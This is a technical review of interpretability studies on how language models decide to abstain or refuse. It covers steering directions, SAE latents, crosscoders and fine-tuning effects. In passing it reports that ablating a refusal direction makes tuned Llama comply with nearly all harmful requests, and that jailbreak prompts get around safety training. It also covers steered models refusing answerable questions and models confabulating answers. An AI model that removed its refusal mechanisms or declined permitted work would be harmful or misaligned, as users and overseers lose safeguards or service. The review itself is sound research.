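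It is also uncertain whether the mechanism involves self-knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude may only be guessing what it is likely to know from the entities in the question. The label "known answer" should not settle this, because the researchers chose it after seeing when the features were active, and some were active for Karpathy even though no correct answer was available. Comparing questions that Claude can and can't answer about the same famous person would help here too. If the known-answer features were equally active for both, they would reflect familiarity with the person, but if they were weaker for the questions Claude can't answer, Claude would have some knowledge of what it can recall.

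### Directions that push a model towards abstaining

A circuit describes how features affect one another on a particular prompt. An abstention direction is a simpler object: a single vector that makes a model more likely to abstain when researchers add it to the activations. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions for three causes of abstention, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of prompts that share a template and differ only in one part, the slot:

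| Cause | Prompt that calls for abstention | Matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful request | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan |

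They computed each direction from 64 pairs as the difference between the average activations at the prompt's last token, then scaled it to length 1. They steered the model by adding m times this direction, where a positive m should increase abstention and a negative m should reduce it.

Earlier work on safety refusal usually took harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated datasets, so the direction could also capture differences in topic or style. When Itai and colleagues built directions from unmatched prompts in this way, steering had a smaller effect for all three causes.

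They tested the matched directions on 128 new pairs per cause, with m set to 16 or −16. Adding a direction in the middle layers raised the rate of abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented entities. It could not raise the rate on harmful requests because Qwen3-4B already declined all of them. Subtracting a direction lowered the rate for all three causes. Steering in the early layers often produced broken text, and random vectors had no systematic effect. The results were nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

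Adding the directions also made Qwen3-4B decline more of the matched prompts, which it could have answered. This suggests that the directions act on the output state, because a direction that only helped the model notice ambiguity should have little effect on unambiguous questions.

In one published example, Qwen3-4B was asked when "the bill" on the Pledge of Allegiance was introduced, and it answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it wrote in its reasoning that there had been several pieces of legislation and asked the user which bill was meant. Itai and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's recognition of uncertainty. That may be right, but a model steered toward abstaining might also produce a plausible reason for doing so. Counting how often the steered model calls clear questions ambiguous would help distinguish these explanations.

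Steering with the missing-knowledge or harmful-request direction also changed abstention for the other two causes. Steering with the ambiguity direction also changed abstention for missing knowledge, but not for harmful requests. The three directions are only slightly similar, though more so than random vectors. At the most effective layers, the cosine similarity was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. Random vectors in 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

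A small overlap could still matter because the steering was strong. A push of 16 along the ambiguity direction also moves the activation by about 16 × 0.16 ≈ 2.6 along the missing-knowledge direction. The matched directions had noticeable effects even at low strengths, so this shift might explain some of the cross-effects. The rest could arise in later layers, if separate signals feed into the same output.

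The missing-knowledge direction may also partly represent unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge in general, because all of its prompts that call for abstention contain invented entities. These prompts resemble the question about Batkin, not the one about Karpathy, where the name is real and only the fact is missing. The tests could not reveal this problem because they used new prompt pairs built in the same way. A fairer test would steer the model on difficult questions about famous people.

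### Abstention and safety refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku begins both its safety refusals and its abstentions with "I apologize". If the two behaviours share an output state, changing one could affect the other, and researchers could mistake a general tendency to decline for a signal of missing knowledge.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, first looked for a direction common to several kinds of unanswerable question. In three tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they computed separate directions for passages that lack the answer, maths problems that have no solution and questions with false premises. The directions had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 with one another. The researchers then used singular value decomposition to find the axis that best represents all three, namely the unit vector v that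 maximises

(v·d₁)² + (v·d₂)² + (v·d₃)²

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three directions scaled to length 1. This axis accounted for 55 to 67% of their total squared length. For three completely unrelated directions the share would be 33%, so the common part is substantial, though each kind of question also keeps a part of its own.

Steering along the common axis made the models abstain on 78 to 100% of answerable questions that they had previously answered. The rate was 88 to 93% on TriviaQA, which the researchers had not used to find the axis. Steering along a random direction with the same strength never produced a rate above 13% on the three original kinds of question. However, these rates include responses that express doubt and then give an answer. Qwen did this in 60% of responses and withheld an answer completely in only 28%. Llama withheld an answer completely in 97% of responses and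 Gemma in 83%.

The wording of the responses distinguishes abstention from safety refusal more clearly. When Lim and colleagues asked the Llama model who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, adding the abstention direction made it respond that there was no record of such a person. Adding a safety-refusal direction made it respond that it could not provide information on that. Across models, 87 to 96% of responses under the abstention direction referred to uncertainty, missing information or a faulty premise, while 96 to 100% of those under the safety direction used safety language.

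Even so, interventions on the abstention direction also affected safety refusal, so developers who change one behaviour need to test the other. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* compared the two directions in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, according to Lim and colleagues, found that the behaviours do not depend on the same dominant direction. These findings are compatible because two behaviours can have different main directions and still influence each other.

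Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap between the abstention and safety-refusal directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might ask how to find the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and how to find a real person's private number, with an answerable or harmless version of each question as a control. They kept a set only if all six of their models declined the first two prompts and answered both controls.

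They also split each direction into a common part, along the line midway between the two, and a part specific to its type. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a possible 1. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows directly from the angle θ between the directions:

length of the common part = cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ)/2)

Two directions at right angles would still score 0.71. The cosine similarity is the more informative number.

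Estimates of this similarity vary widely between studies:

| Study | Contrast used to find the non-safety direction | Similarity to safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* | Possible and impossible maths and coding problems | Close to 0 |
| Itai and colleagues | Real and invented entities | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Common part of three kinds of unanswerable question | 0.25–0.68 |
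| Son and colleagues | Questions the models answered and ones they declined | 0.70–0.79 |

The distinction between trigger and output explains some of this variation. There is no obvious reason for a signal that an equation is impossible to resemble a signal that a request is harmful. Son and colleagues, however, selected prompts by how the models responded, so both of their directions include whatever precedes declining to answer. Their two types of prompt also share topics and wording, which could make the directions even more similar.

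But this cannot be the whole explanation. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, even the direction defined by the models' behaviour was almost at right angles to the direction for safety refusal. Pointing out that a problem has no solution may be a different kind of response from declining to help. The studies also used different models, so their numbers are not strictly comparable.

Son and colleagues also found that the probes transferred better in one direction than the other. A probe trained to separate harmful requests from their controls was 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions, but a probe trained on the knowledge questions was only 58 to 63% accurate on the harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that safety refusal depends more on the shared component. The knowledge probe may also have learned an easier cue. It was about 95% accurate on knowledge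 questions, possibly because it detected invented names, which would not help it recognise harmful requests.

On one account, a model first commits to declining and then specifies the grounds. In the final layers, the direction shared by both types of declining promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two types' directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". Steering along the parts specific to each type changed the reasons the models gave.

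However, the order of events is less certain than this description implies. The gap between the two probes already exists in the early layers, so the activations must contain information about the cause of a refusal long before the final layers. Perhaps only the choice of words to express that cause appears late.

### The first word of an abstention

The output state could be a lasting decision to withhold an answer, or little more than a choice of opening words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined the activations just before the first word in tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The 784 questions covered science, history, culture and cinema, and many concerned events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and abstained on 147. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations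 because the model states them as confidently as correct ones.

A linear probe could distinguish upcoming abstentions from upcoming confabulations. It was more accurate than the best classifier based on the question alone, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 points for Gemma. For Llama the advantage was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits.

The probe's direction in Qwen turned out to be closely tied to particular words. When Kazei translated it into vocabulary items, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Qwen's abstentions nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei then added or subtracted this direction once, at the last token of the prompt, using 30 questions for each type of original response. The strength is given relative to the typical length of the activation vector:

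| Original response | Push | Openings typical of an abstention | Complete response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.9 towards abstaining | 97% | 30% abstain |
| Correct answer | 0.9 towards abstaining | 63% | 57% still correct |
| Abstention | 1.2 away from abstaining | 0% | 77% wrong answers |
| Correct answer | 1.2 away from abstaining | 0% | 93% still correct |

Pushing the activations towards abstaining almost completely controlled the opening words, but most responses that had been wrong still went on to give an answer ("As of 2024…" can introduce a fact as easily as an abstention). When Kazei wrote the opening words for the model and left the activations alone, about a third of the responses again ended as abstentions. So in Qwen3-1.7B, the direction seems to do little beyond selecting the first word.

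When the opposite push prevented the model from opening with an abstention, it mostly gave wrong answers, so it had not been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. Answers that were already correct stayed correct. The direction affects whether the model attempts an answer, but getting it right still depends on the stored facts.

Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. A very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into abstentions, but pushes that large can disrupt a model in other ways. Pushes shorter than the activation vector converted 30 to 40%, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 suitable wrong answers, too few for a clear result.

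Besides the probe's direction, Kazei tested an SAE latent's direction and one optimised to produce the opening words of an abstention. The three are between 50 and 81 degrees apart, yet each made Qwen begin its response like an abstention on most of the questions it had previously answered wrongly. A low cosine similarity between two abstention directions, or between an abstention direction and a safety-refusal direction, is therefore weak evidence that they work through separate mechanisms.

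The trigger for abstention in Qwen3-1.7B may be narrow. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the training cutoff. The model never abstained on the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Nearly every question about later events mentions a year, which a model could use as a surface cue. The year cannot be the only trigger, since the model also attempted many of these questions, and the probe still beat the text classifiers by 9.6 points when Kazei looked only at questions about later events. But if the model abstained based on a general signal of missing knowledge, it should have abstained on at least a few of the obscure questions.

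Kazei concludes from these results that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs special activity to abstain, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An SAE with 32,768 latents supports this. Several latents are more active before abstentions, including one that promotes the opening "As", but Kazei found none that marks confabulations. This evidence is less direct than a traced circuit. The SAE came from the base model and captured only about half of the variation in the tuned model's activations, so it could have missed a signal.

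Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, which is closer to Claude's behaviour. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which response is the default. If so, abstention fine-tuning could either make abstention the default and let recognition of a known answer suppress it, or leave answering as the default and let a signal of missing knowledge interrupt it. On questions that activate neither signal, a model with the first design (the Claude type) would abstain, and one with the second (the Qwen type) would guess.

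## Four accounts of what abstention fine-tuning changes

Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default, while Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. In either kind of model, abstention fine-tuning has to make the output depend on whether the model can answer the question. The training examples specify only the output, and at least four internal changes could produce it. These changes lead to different behaviour on questions unlike the training data.

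On the reuse account, the base model already has a signal of missing knowledge, such as Gemma 2's unknown-entity latent, and training connects it to the abstention direction. The signal stays largely the same. The tuned model should then abstain wherever the signal is active, even on subjects the training data did not cover. It should also fail to abstain correctly wherever the signal is wrong. For example, if the signal only measures familiarity, the model will still make up a paper by Andrej Karpathy because his name is familiar.

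In the assembly account, training combines existing signals into a feature that the base model lacked. For example, a model that answers questions about documents should abstain only if the passage lacks the answer and the model can't recall it. The base model may have a signal for each condition but nothing that represents both together. The new feature should carry over to other subjects as long as each of its components does.

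Under the surface-cue account, training teaches the model to abstain in response to features of a question's wording or topic, such as an odd-sounding name or a recent year. The model does well on test questions that resemble the training data and badly where the cue is missing or misleading. The format of a prompt can also act as a cue. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that abstain on questions they could answer because the prompt offers that option. It attributes this mainly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

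If fine-tuning only shifts the threshold for abstaining, the model abstains more often on all questions but is no better at telling which ones it can answer. The mix of training examples can move this threshold. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 20,000 questions and varied how many had "I don't know" as the target answer. When fewer did, the models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

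### Reuse as a change to one weight matrix

The simplest form of reuse takes one line of algebra. Let x be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and let k be a vector of length 1 along the "unknown" signal, so that k·x is the signal's strength. Let r be the abstention direction. A layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose that fine-tuning adds η r kᵀ to this matrix, where η is a number:

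(W + η r kᵀ)x = Wx + η(k·x)r

The matrix r kᵀ is the outer product of the two directions, with entry rᵢkⱼ in row i and column j. It has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of r. The layer still produces its old output Wx, but now also pushes the model towards abstaining in proportion to the signal. With invented values of η = 2, k·x = 3 for Michael Batkin and k·x = −1 for Michael Jordan, the push is 6 for Batkin and −2 for Jordan. The signal entering the layer has not changed, because earlier layers computed x. If r is at right angles to k, the new term also leaves the signal's strength unchanged after this layer.

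The other accounts fit the same notation. For a surface cue with direction c, the new term is η(c·x)r. For a shifted threshold, it is βr, which is the same for every question. For assembly, it is η f(x)r, where f combines several signals. In the document example, f could be max(0, p + q − 1), where p is 1 if the passage lacks the answer and 0 otherwise, and q is 1 if recall fails and 0 otherwise.

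Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found weight gradients close to rank one. They taught Qwen3 reasoning models to abstain using a single maths problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. Each model learned to match the next-word probabilities it produces when a prompt tells it to abstain on unanswerable questions. At the start of training, the gradient for a typical weight matrix in the 4-billion-parameter model had an effective rank of 1.46, where 1 would mean exactly rank one.

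Some of this is expected, because each token contributes a rank-one term to the gradient and all the tokens came from responses to one problem. But a batch of other unanswerable problems gave an even lower value of 1.37, so using a single problem can't fully explain it. The bigger difficulty is that connecting a surface cue to abstention also takes only a rank-one change, so the rank doesn't show which direction the new connection reads from.

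Reuse can also involve more than adding one connection. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one of the tasks. Refusal relied on the components that had mattered most for the original task, rather than on a separate change at the output. In models whose pre-training had balanced the tasks, this sharing also appeared to cause excessive refusal.

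### When a combination is more than a sum

Assembly can be hard to distinguish from reuse. If training makes abstention depend on a weighted sum of two signals, that sum is itself a direction in the base model, and a probe could have found it before training. Assembly is clearly different from reuse only when abstention depends on the signals in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.

Negation is such a case. A direction that encodes how closely a city and a country are associated gives the wrong answer for negated statements, because the word "not" reverses what the association implies about whether the statement is true. A weighted sum of the signals for association and negation cannot produce this reversal.

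Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B using d′, a measure that is 0 when a classifier can't separate two groups and negative when it ranks them in the wrong order. In the base models, a probe trained on plain statements ranked negated ones in the wrong order, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way on the tuned models scored 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus.

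A probe trained only on negated statements was already perfect in both base models, but this does not show that the models had combined the two signals, because the probe could succeed by using the association in reverse. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model represents the statement. When Laubrock copied the tuned model's layer-12 activations at the statement's tokens into the base model, this reproduced 82% of the improvement in its answers. A missing-knowledge feature built in this way would be new, even if all its components came from pre-training.

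### A toy example of a surface cue

Training can favour a surface cue even when an accurate signal is available. In an invented example, a model computes an abstention score as a weighted sum of two numbers. The "unknown" signal is 1 if the model doesn't know the answer and −1 if it does. The surface cue is 2 if the name sounds odd and −2 if it sounds ordinary. The target score is 1 for abstaining and −1 for answering.

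In the training data, every unknown name sounds odd and every known name sounds ordinary. Any weights w₁ and w₂ with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 therefore fit perfectly. If gradient descent starts from zero, every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so it arrives at the solution with the smallest norm:

(w₁, w₂) = (1, 2)/5 = (0.2, 0.4)

| Question | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
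| Unknown person, odd name (as in training) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Unknown person, ordinary name | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Known person, odd name | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The cue accounts for four fifths of the score in training. When the cue is reversed, the model answers a question about an unknown person and abstains on one about a known person. Signal and cue were equally reliable in training, but the cue received more weight because it was larger. For a cue of size m, the score for an unknown person with an ordinary name is (1 − m²)/(1 + m²), which is negative when m > 1.

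Adding training cases in which the signal and the name disagree can fix this. An unknown person with an ordinary name requires w₁ − 2w₂ = 1. Combined with the original condition, this leaves only the weights (1, 0), so the model relies entirely on the signal. In principle one such case is enough, but if they make up only 1% of the training cases, the correction is about 150 times slower than the initial fit. Fine-tuning is often short (An and colleagues went through their data three times), so a few conflicting examples may have little effect.

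A real model starts from pre-trained weights and has far more than two inputs, so the numbers are only illustrative. The example shows only that an accurate signal in the base model does not guarantee that fine-tuning will use it.

Laubrock produced a similar reversal in a real model, though for a different judgement from abstention. OLMo 2 7B was fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text. The tuned model was almost perfect on new news texts, with a d′ of 4.28, and fairly good on textbook summaries, with 1.39. On short chat messages it scored −0.58, which is below chance, compared with 0.04 without the added judgements. Some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats.

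A probe trained on the chats could still identify who wrote them from the tuned model's activations, about as well as before fine-tuning. The model's answers instead followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. Fine-tuning had thus reused a base-model signal that was valid only for some kinds of text. Fine-tuning can therefore reuse a signal that is itself a surface cue, and reuse helps with new questions only if the signal is valid for them.

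### Tests that distinguish the accounts

Four tests help to tell the accounts apart. The table lists the result to expect from each if only one account were true:

| Account | Does a probe from the base model still work? | Does removing the old direction reduce abstention? | What does abstention follow when the cue is reversed? | What happens to the trade-off between useful and needless abstentions? |
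|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Yes | Yes, strongly | The signal | It improves |
| Assembly | Yes, for the components | Partly | The combined feature | It improves |
| Surface cue | Probably | Hardly | The cue | It improves only where the cue holds |
| Shifted threshold | Yes | Only if the base model's output already depended on it | Whatever it followed before | It stays the same, but the model abstains more |

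The first column has nearly the same entry in every row, so the probe test can count against reuse but can't establish it.

A probe can also keep working when the representation has changed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to later models built from these. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the main test set changed by less than 0.03. Even at 35 degrees, the old direction keeps cos 35° ≈ 0.82 of the separation between the group averages. The probe may also be relying on the wording of the prompt, which is the same for the base model and the later one. The probes outperformed a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on the main test set, but by as little as 0.03 on a second set.

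If the probe fails, the signal may have moved rather than disappeared. *SEAT* (2025) proposes that models lose the ability to abstain when fine-tuning on new facts shifts their activations too far. Fitting a new probe to the tuned model would show whether the information is still there. Whether a probe transfers also depends on which token it reads. In Laubrock's authorship experiments, probes transferred well at the tokens of the text but much less well at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms.

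Removing the signal's direction from the tuned model is a more direct test. Ferrando and colleagues did this by changing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, where d is the direction scaled to length 1:

W_new = W − d(dᵀW)

After this change, no layer can write along d. In the toy example, removing the signal lowers the score for an unknown person with an odd name only from 1.0 to 0.8, so the model still abstains, whereas a model that relied on the signal alone would stop abstaining.

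However, a drop in abstention could have other causes. Gemma 2's unknown-entity direction also reduces attention to the entity's name, so removing the direction may lead the model to answer because it extracts more attributes. The direction may also overlap with the abstention direction, in which case removing it impairs the model's ability to abstain rather than the signal that triggers abstention. Researchers could check for overlap by testing whether the edited model still abstains for an unrelated reason, such as an ambiguous question. If removing the direction does not reduce abstention, the model may carry the same information along other directions.

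Steering is weaker evidence than removal. In the toy example, a known person with an ordinary name has a score of −1. Adding 10 to the signal raises the score to 1, so the model abstains, even though the signal normally supplies only a fifth of the score. Successful steering shows that a path from the signal to abstention exists, but not that the model normally uses it.

Some of the measured effect may also come from degenerate responses. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, an apparent effect of 34 percentage points on passage questions in Mistral-7B fell to 4 points when the researchers excluded them. A better test of how the model normally uses the signal would swap the signal's natural values between matched questions, for example by giving the prompt about Batkin the value from the prompt about Jordan.

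Reversing the cue most clearly separates the reuse account from the surface-cue account, because the two then imply opposite behaviour. Researchers can ask about unknown people with ordinary names and famous people with unusual ones. But they can only reverse cues they have thought of. Changing a name may also change the signal, as the misspelling "Michael Joordan" may do in Gemma 2, so they need to measure the signal on the new questions too.

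Li and Gu used a related control during training. They restored the missing rate to the payphone problem, kept the other words the same and trained on that version instead. Abstention no longer improved, so the wording shared by the two versions was not enough to cause the improvement. But the restored problem has an answer, so training on it no longer encouraged the model to abstain. The control therefore does not show which feature of the unanswerable version the model had learned to respond to.

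To detect a shifted threshold, researchers need to compare two rates. H is the share of questions the model would get wrong on which it abstains, and F is the share of questions it would get right on which it abstains. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. The following numbers are invented:

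| Model | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| After a shift of the threshold only | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| After an improvement in discrimination | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |

The second model abstains on far more of its errors than the first but is on the same trade-off curve, while the third is on a better one. Researchers can compute a curve even for a base model that almost never abstains, by comparing the probability the model assigns to "I don't know" with the probability it assigns to its answer. Laubrock used the same approach for models that classified nearly every text the same way.

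Small changes in the curve mean little. When Laubrock told models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts were written by AI, which should have shifted only the threshold, d′ also changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Fine-tuning can change which questions a model answers correctly, so both curves need to use the same labels. On questions that resemble the training data, a surface cue can improve the curve as much as reusing the internal signal would, so researchers also have to measure the curve on questions where the cue no longer holds.

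## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Google released Gemma 2 2B as both a base model and a chat model, so researchers can take a signal from the base model and test whether abstention in the chat model depends on it. Ferrando and colleagues did this with the known-entity and unknown-entity latents. The chat model suits this test because Google's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage abstention.

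### Steering the chat model with base-model latents

The researchers asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and counted a response as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Without steering, the model abstained on some questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the abstention rate to almost 100% for players, films, cities and songs. Adding the known-entity direction instead lowered the rate slightly. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when steered with the known-entity direction.

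As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents in the same layers and at the same strength. They conclude from the comparison that the entity-recognition directions themselves affect abstention.

The chat model abstained far less often after the unknown-entity direction was removed from its weights. This is stronger evidence than the steering result, although only the steering experiment used random latents as a control. The drop in abstention could also come from increased attention to the name or from damage to the abstention direction.

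The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned Llama model already abstained on most questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also asked it about known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it abstain more and removing the direction made it abstain less, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention.

The unknown-entity direction had the larger effect in all three models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the known-answer features had more effect than the unfamiliar-name features. Gemma and Llama may therefore be closer to the design in which a signal of missing knowledge stops a model that would otherwise answer. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different methods and intervention strengths.

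### How strong a push abstention takes

Besides the main experiment, with its strengths of 400 to 550, the researchers published the chat model's responses to one question, where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, at a range of strengths of the unknown-entity direction:

| Strength | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | It has no access to real-time information |
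| 400 | It could not find any information about such a player |
| 500 | It describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | It is unable to give details about his birthplace |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | It takes him for a soccer player called Leo Barnhart |
| 1,100 and 1,200 | Partly garbled text |

Abstention begins at a steering strength of 200, where the added vector is roughly as long as the activation vector itself. A strength of 100, which was enough to change attention in the base model, only made the answer vaguer. This result comes from a single question, but it suggests that the main experiment used stronger steering than necessary and came fairly close to the range where responses break down. It would be more useful to compare these strengths with the latent's natural activation on names like Barnhorst's, because that is the value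 present when the model isn't steered.

The researchers steered the model by adding the direction at the last token of the name and also at the tokens that close the user's message, just before the answer begins. Adding it at those closing tokens could directly affect the choice of the first word, so the experiment doesn't show that a signal at the name normally travels to the end of the prompt and triggers abstention there.

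Even with these reservations, abstention in the chat model depends on a direction that existed before fine-tuning. This fits the reuse account, which Ferrando and colleagues favour. But their experiment was on the chat model after training, so it does not measure what training changed. The base model might already have a weak connection between unfamiliar names and phrases like "I've never heard of him", since people write such things online. Fine-tuning may then only have strengthened that connection or lowered the threshold for abstaining. Steering the base model in the same way, and measuring how likely the model is to abstain before and after fine-tuning, would help show whether fine-tuning created the connection or modified an existing one.

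### Facts, truth and safety refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made measurements of this kind before and after fine-tuning, although not fine-tuning for abstention. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in three versions: the base model, a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only, and the developer's final instruct model.

They first looked for where the models store facts. They took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model judged the false statement, they replaced its activation at a single token and layer with the activation from the true one, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the relevant information lies.

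The maps hardly differed between versions. For Llama, the researchers compared the base model with two tuned models on seven datasets, and 13 of the 14 correlations were above 0.98, while the other was 0.979. Before comparing the maps, they set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which slightly inflates the correlations. The remaining values are mainly a few peaks at the subject, the object and the last token, and two maps with peaks in the same places will correlate strongly even if the heights differ. On some datasets, a single entry differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

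Activations copied from the base model into the tuned models almost always worked, but activations copied the other way often failed. So the tuned models can still use the old representations of facts, and they have also developed new ones that the base model can't use. This fits the reuse account, which requires the old representations to keep working, but the new ones mean that assembly is still possible.

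*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion for information that a model withholds for safety reasons. The researchers trained probes on a base model's activations to predict its answers about an entity, then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned version. They compared the predictions with the tuned model's answers to jailbreak prompts, which get around safety training. They conclude that instruction tuning does not erase the representations behind the answers it trains a model to withhold.

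The direction that separates true from false statements also persisted after fine-tuning. A probe trained on Llama's base model classified statements in the tuned models almost as well as probes trained on those models did, losing at most 2.3 percentage points and sometimes doing better. Steering the tuned models with the base model's truth direction was about as effective as steering with their own. However, Du and colleagues computed this direction at the last token of a prompt whose examples teach the model to respond "TRUE" or "FALSE". The direction may therefore partly represent the word the model is about to write, and that word would be the same in every version. A model that has not yet produced an answer also needs a different signal from this kind of truth direction.

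Safety refusal changed much more. The researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in each version of Llama. They then added it while the models processed harmless requests, or removed it while they processed harmful ones:

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmless requests declined after adding it | Harmful requests declined after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No intervention | 1% | 99% |
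| SFT | SFT | 100% | 79% |
| SFT | Base | 85% | 99% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct | Base | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction has almost no effect in the instruct model. In the SFT model, adding it produces refusals on 85% of harmless requests, but removing it changes nothing. The SFT model can therefore respond to this direction without depending on it, which is why the removal result in Gemma matters more than the steering result. Directions taken from tuned models also work in base models, so a base model must already have some mechanism by which its activations can produce a refusal.

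These results do not establish that fine-tuning preserves signals about facts and changes the directions that make a model decline, though that would fit the reuse account. The refusals concern harm, so they bear on abstention only by analogy. The comparison may also mix two kinds of direction. The base model declined only 21% of the harmful requests, so the direction computed from it may mostly represent that a request is harmful, while the direction in the tuned models also represents the decision to decline. A low similarity between the two would then be little evidence of how either one changed.

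Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons explain why tuned models express different levels of confidence. These neurons, found in the last layer, make a model's predictions more or less concentrated without changing which word ranks first, so fine-tuning could shift confidence across all questions by adjusting them. But the base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the difference in confidence must come from elsewhere.

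### Latents that appear only in the tuned model

An SAE trained on a base model can miss features that only the tuned model has, which was a limitation of Kazei's search in Qwen3-1.7B. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the activations that the two models produce on the same text and reconstructs both with the same list of active latents, but gives each latent a separate direction in each model:

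h_base ≈ f₁d₁_base + f₂d₂_base + … + b_base

h_chat ≈ f₁d₁_chat + f₂d₂_chat + … + b_chat

Here f₁ is the first latent's activation value, which both models share, and d₁_base and d₁_chat are the latent's directions in the base and chat models. If a latent's direction in the base model has a length close to zero, the base model apparently doesn't use that latent, and researchers call it chat-only.

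*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this criterion can be badly misleading. The original crosscoder keeps the number of active latents low with an L1 penalty, which grows with the lengths of the directions. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, including it improves the base model's reconstruction only slightly. When the penalty outweighs that improvement, training shrinks the base direction to zero, and the concept looks new. The concept also looks new when the crosscoder uses other latents to reconstruct it in the base model.

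To detect such cases, the researchers took the direction of each supposedly chat-only latent and looked for it in the base model. They found the number β_base that makes β_base · f · d_chat fit the base model's activations as closely as possible, and a number β_chat in the same way for the chat model. The ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

is close to 0 for a latent that is really absent from the base model and close to 1 for a latent that is equally present in both.

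They applied this to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 latents trained on web pages and chats. The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, but 67% of them were false because their ratio was above 0.6. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and does not penalise the lengths of directions. It found 134 chat-only latents, of which one was false. The same method found 97 in Llama 3.1 8B, of which 13 were false.

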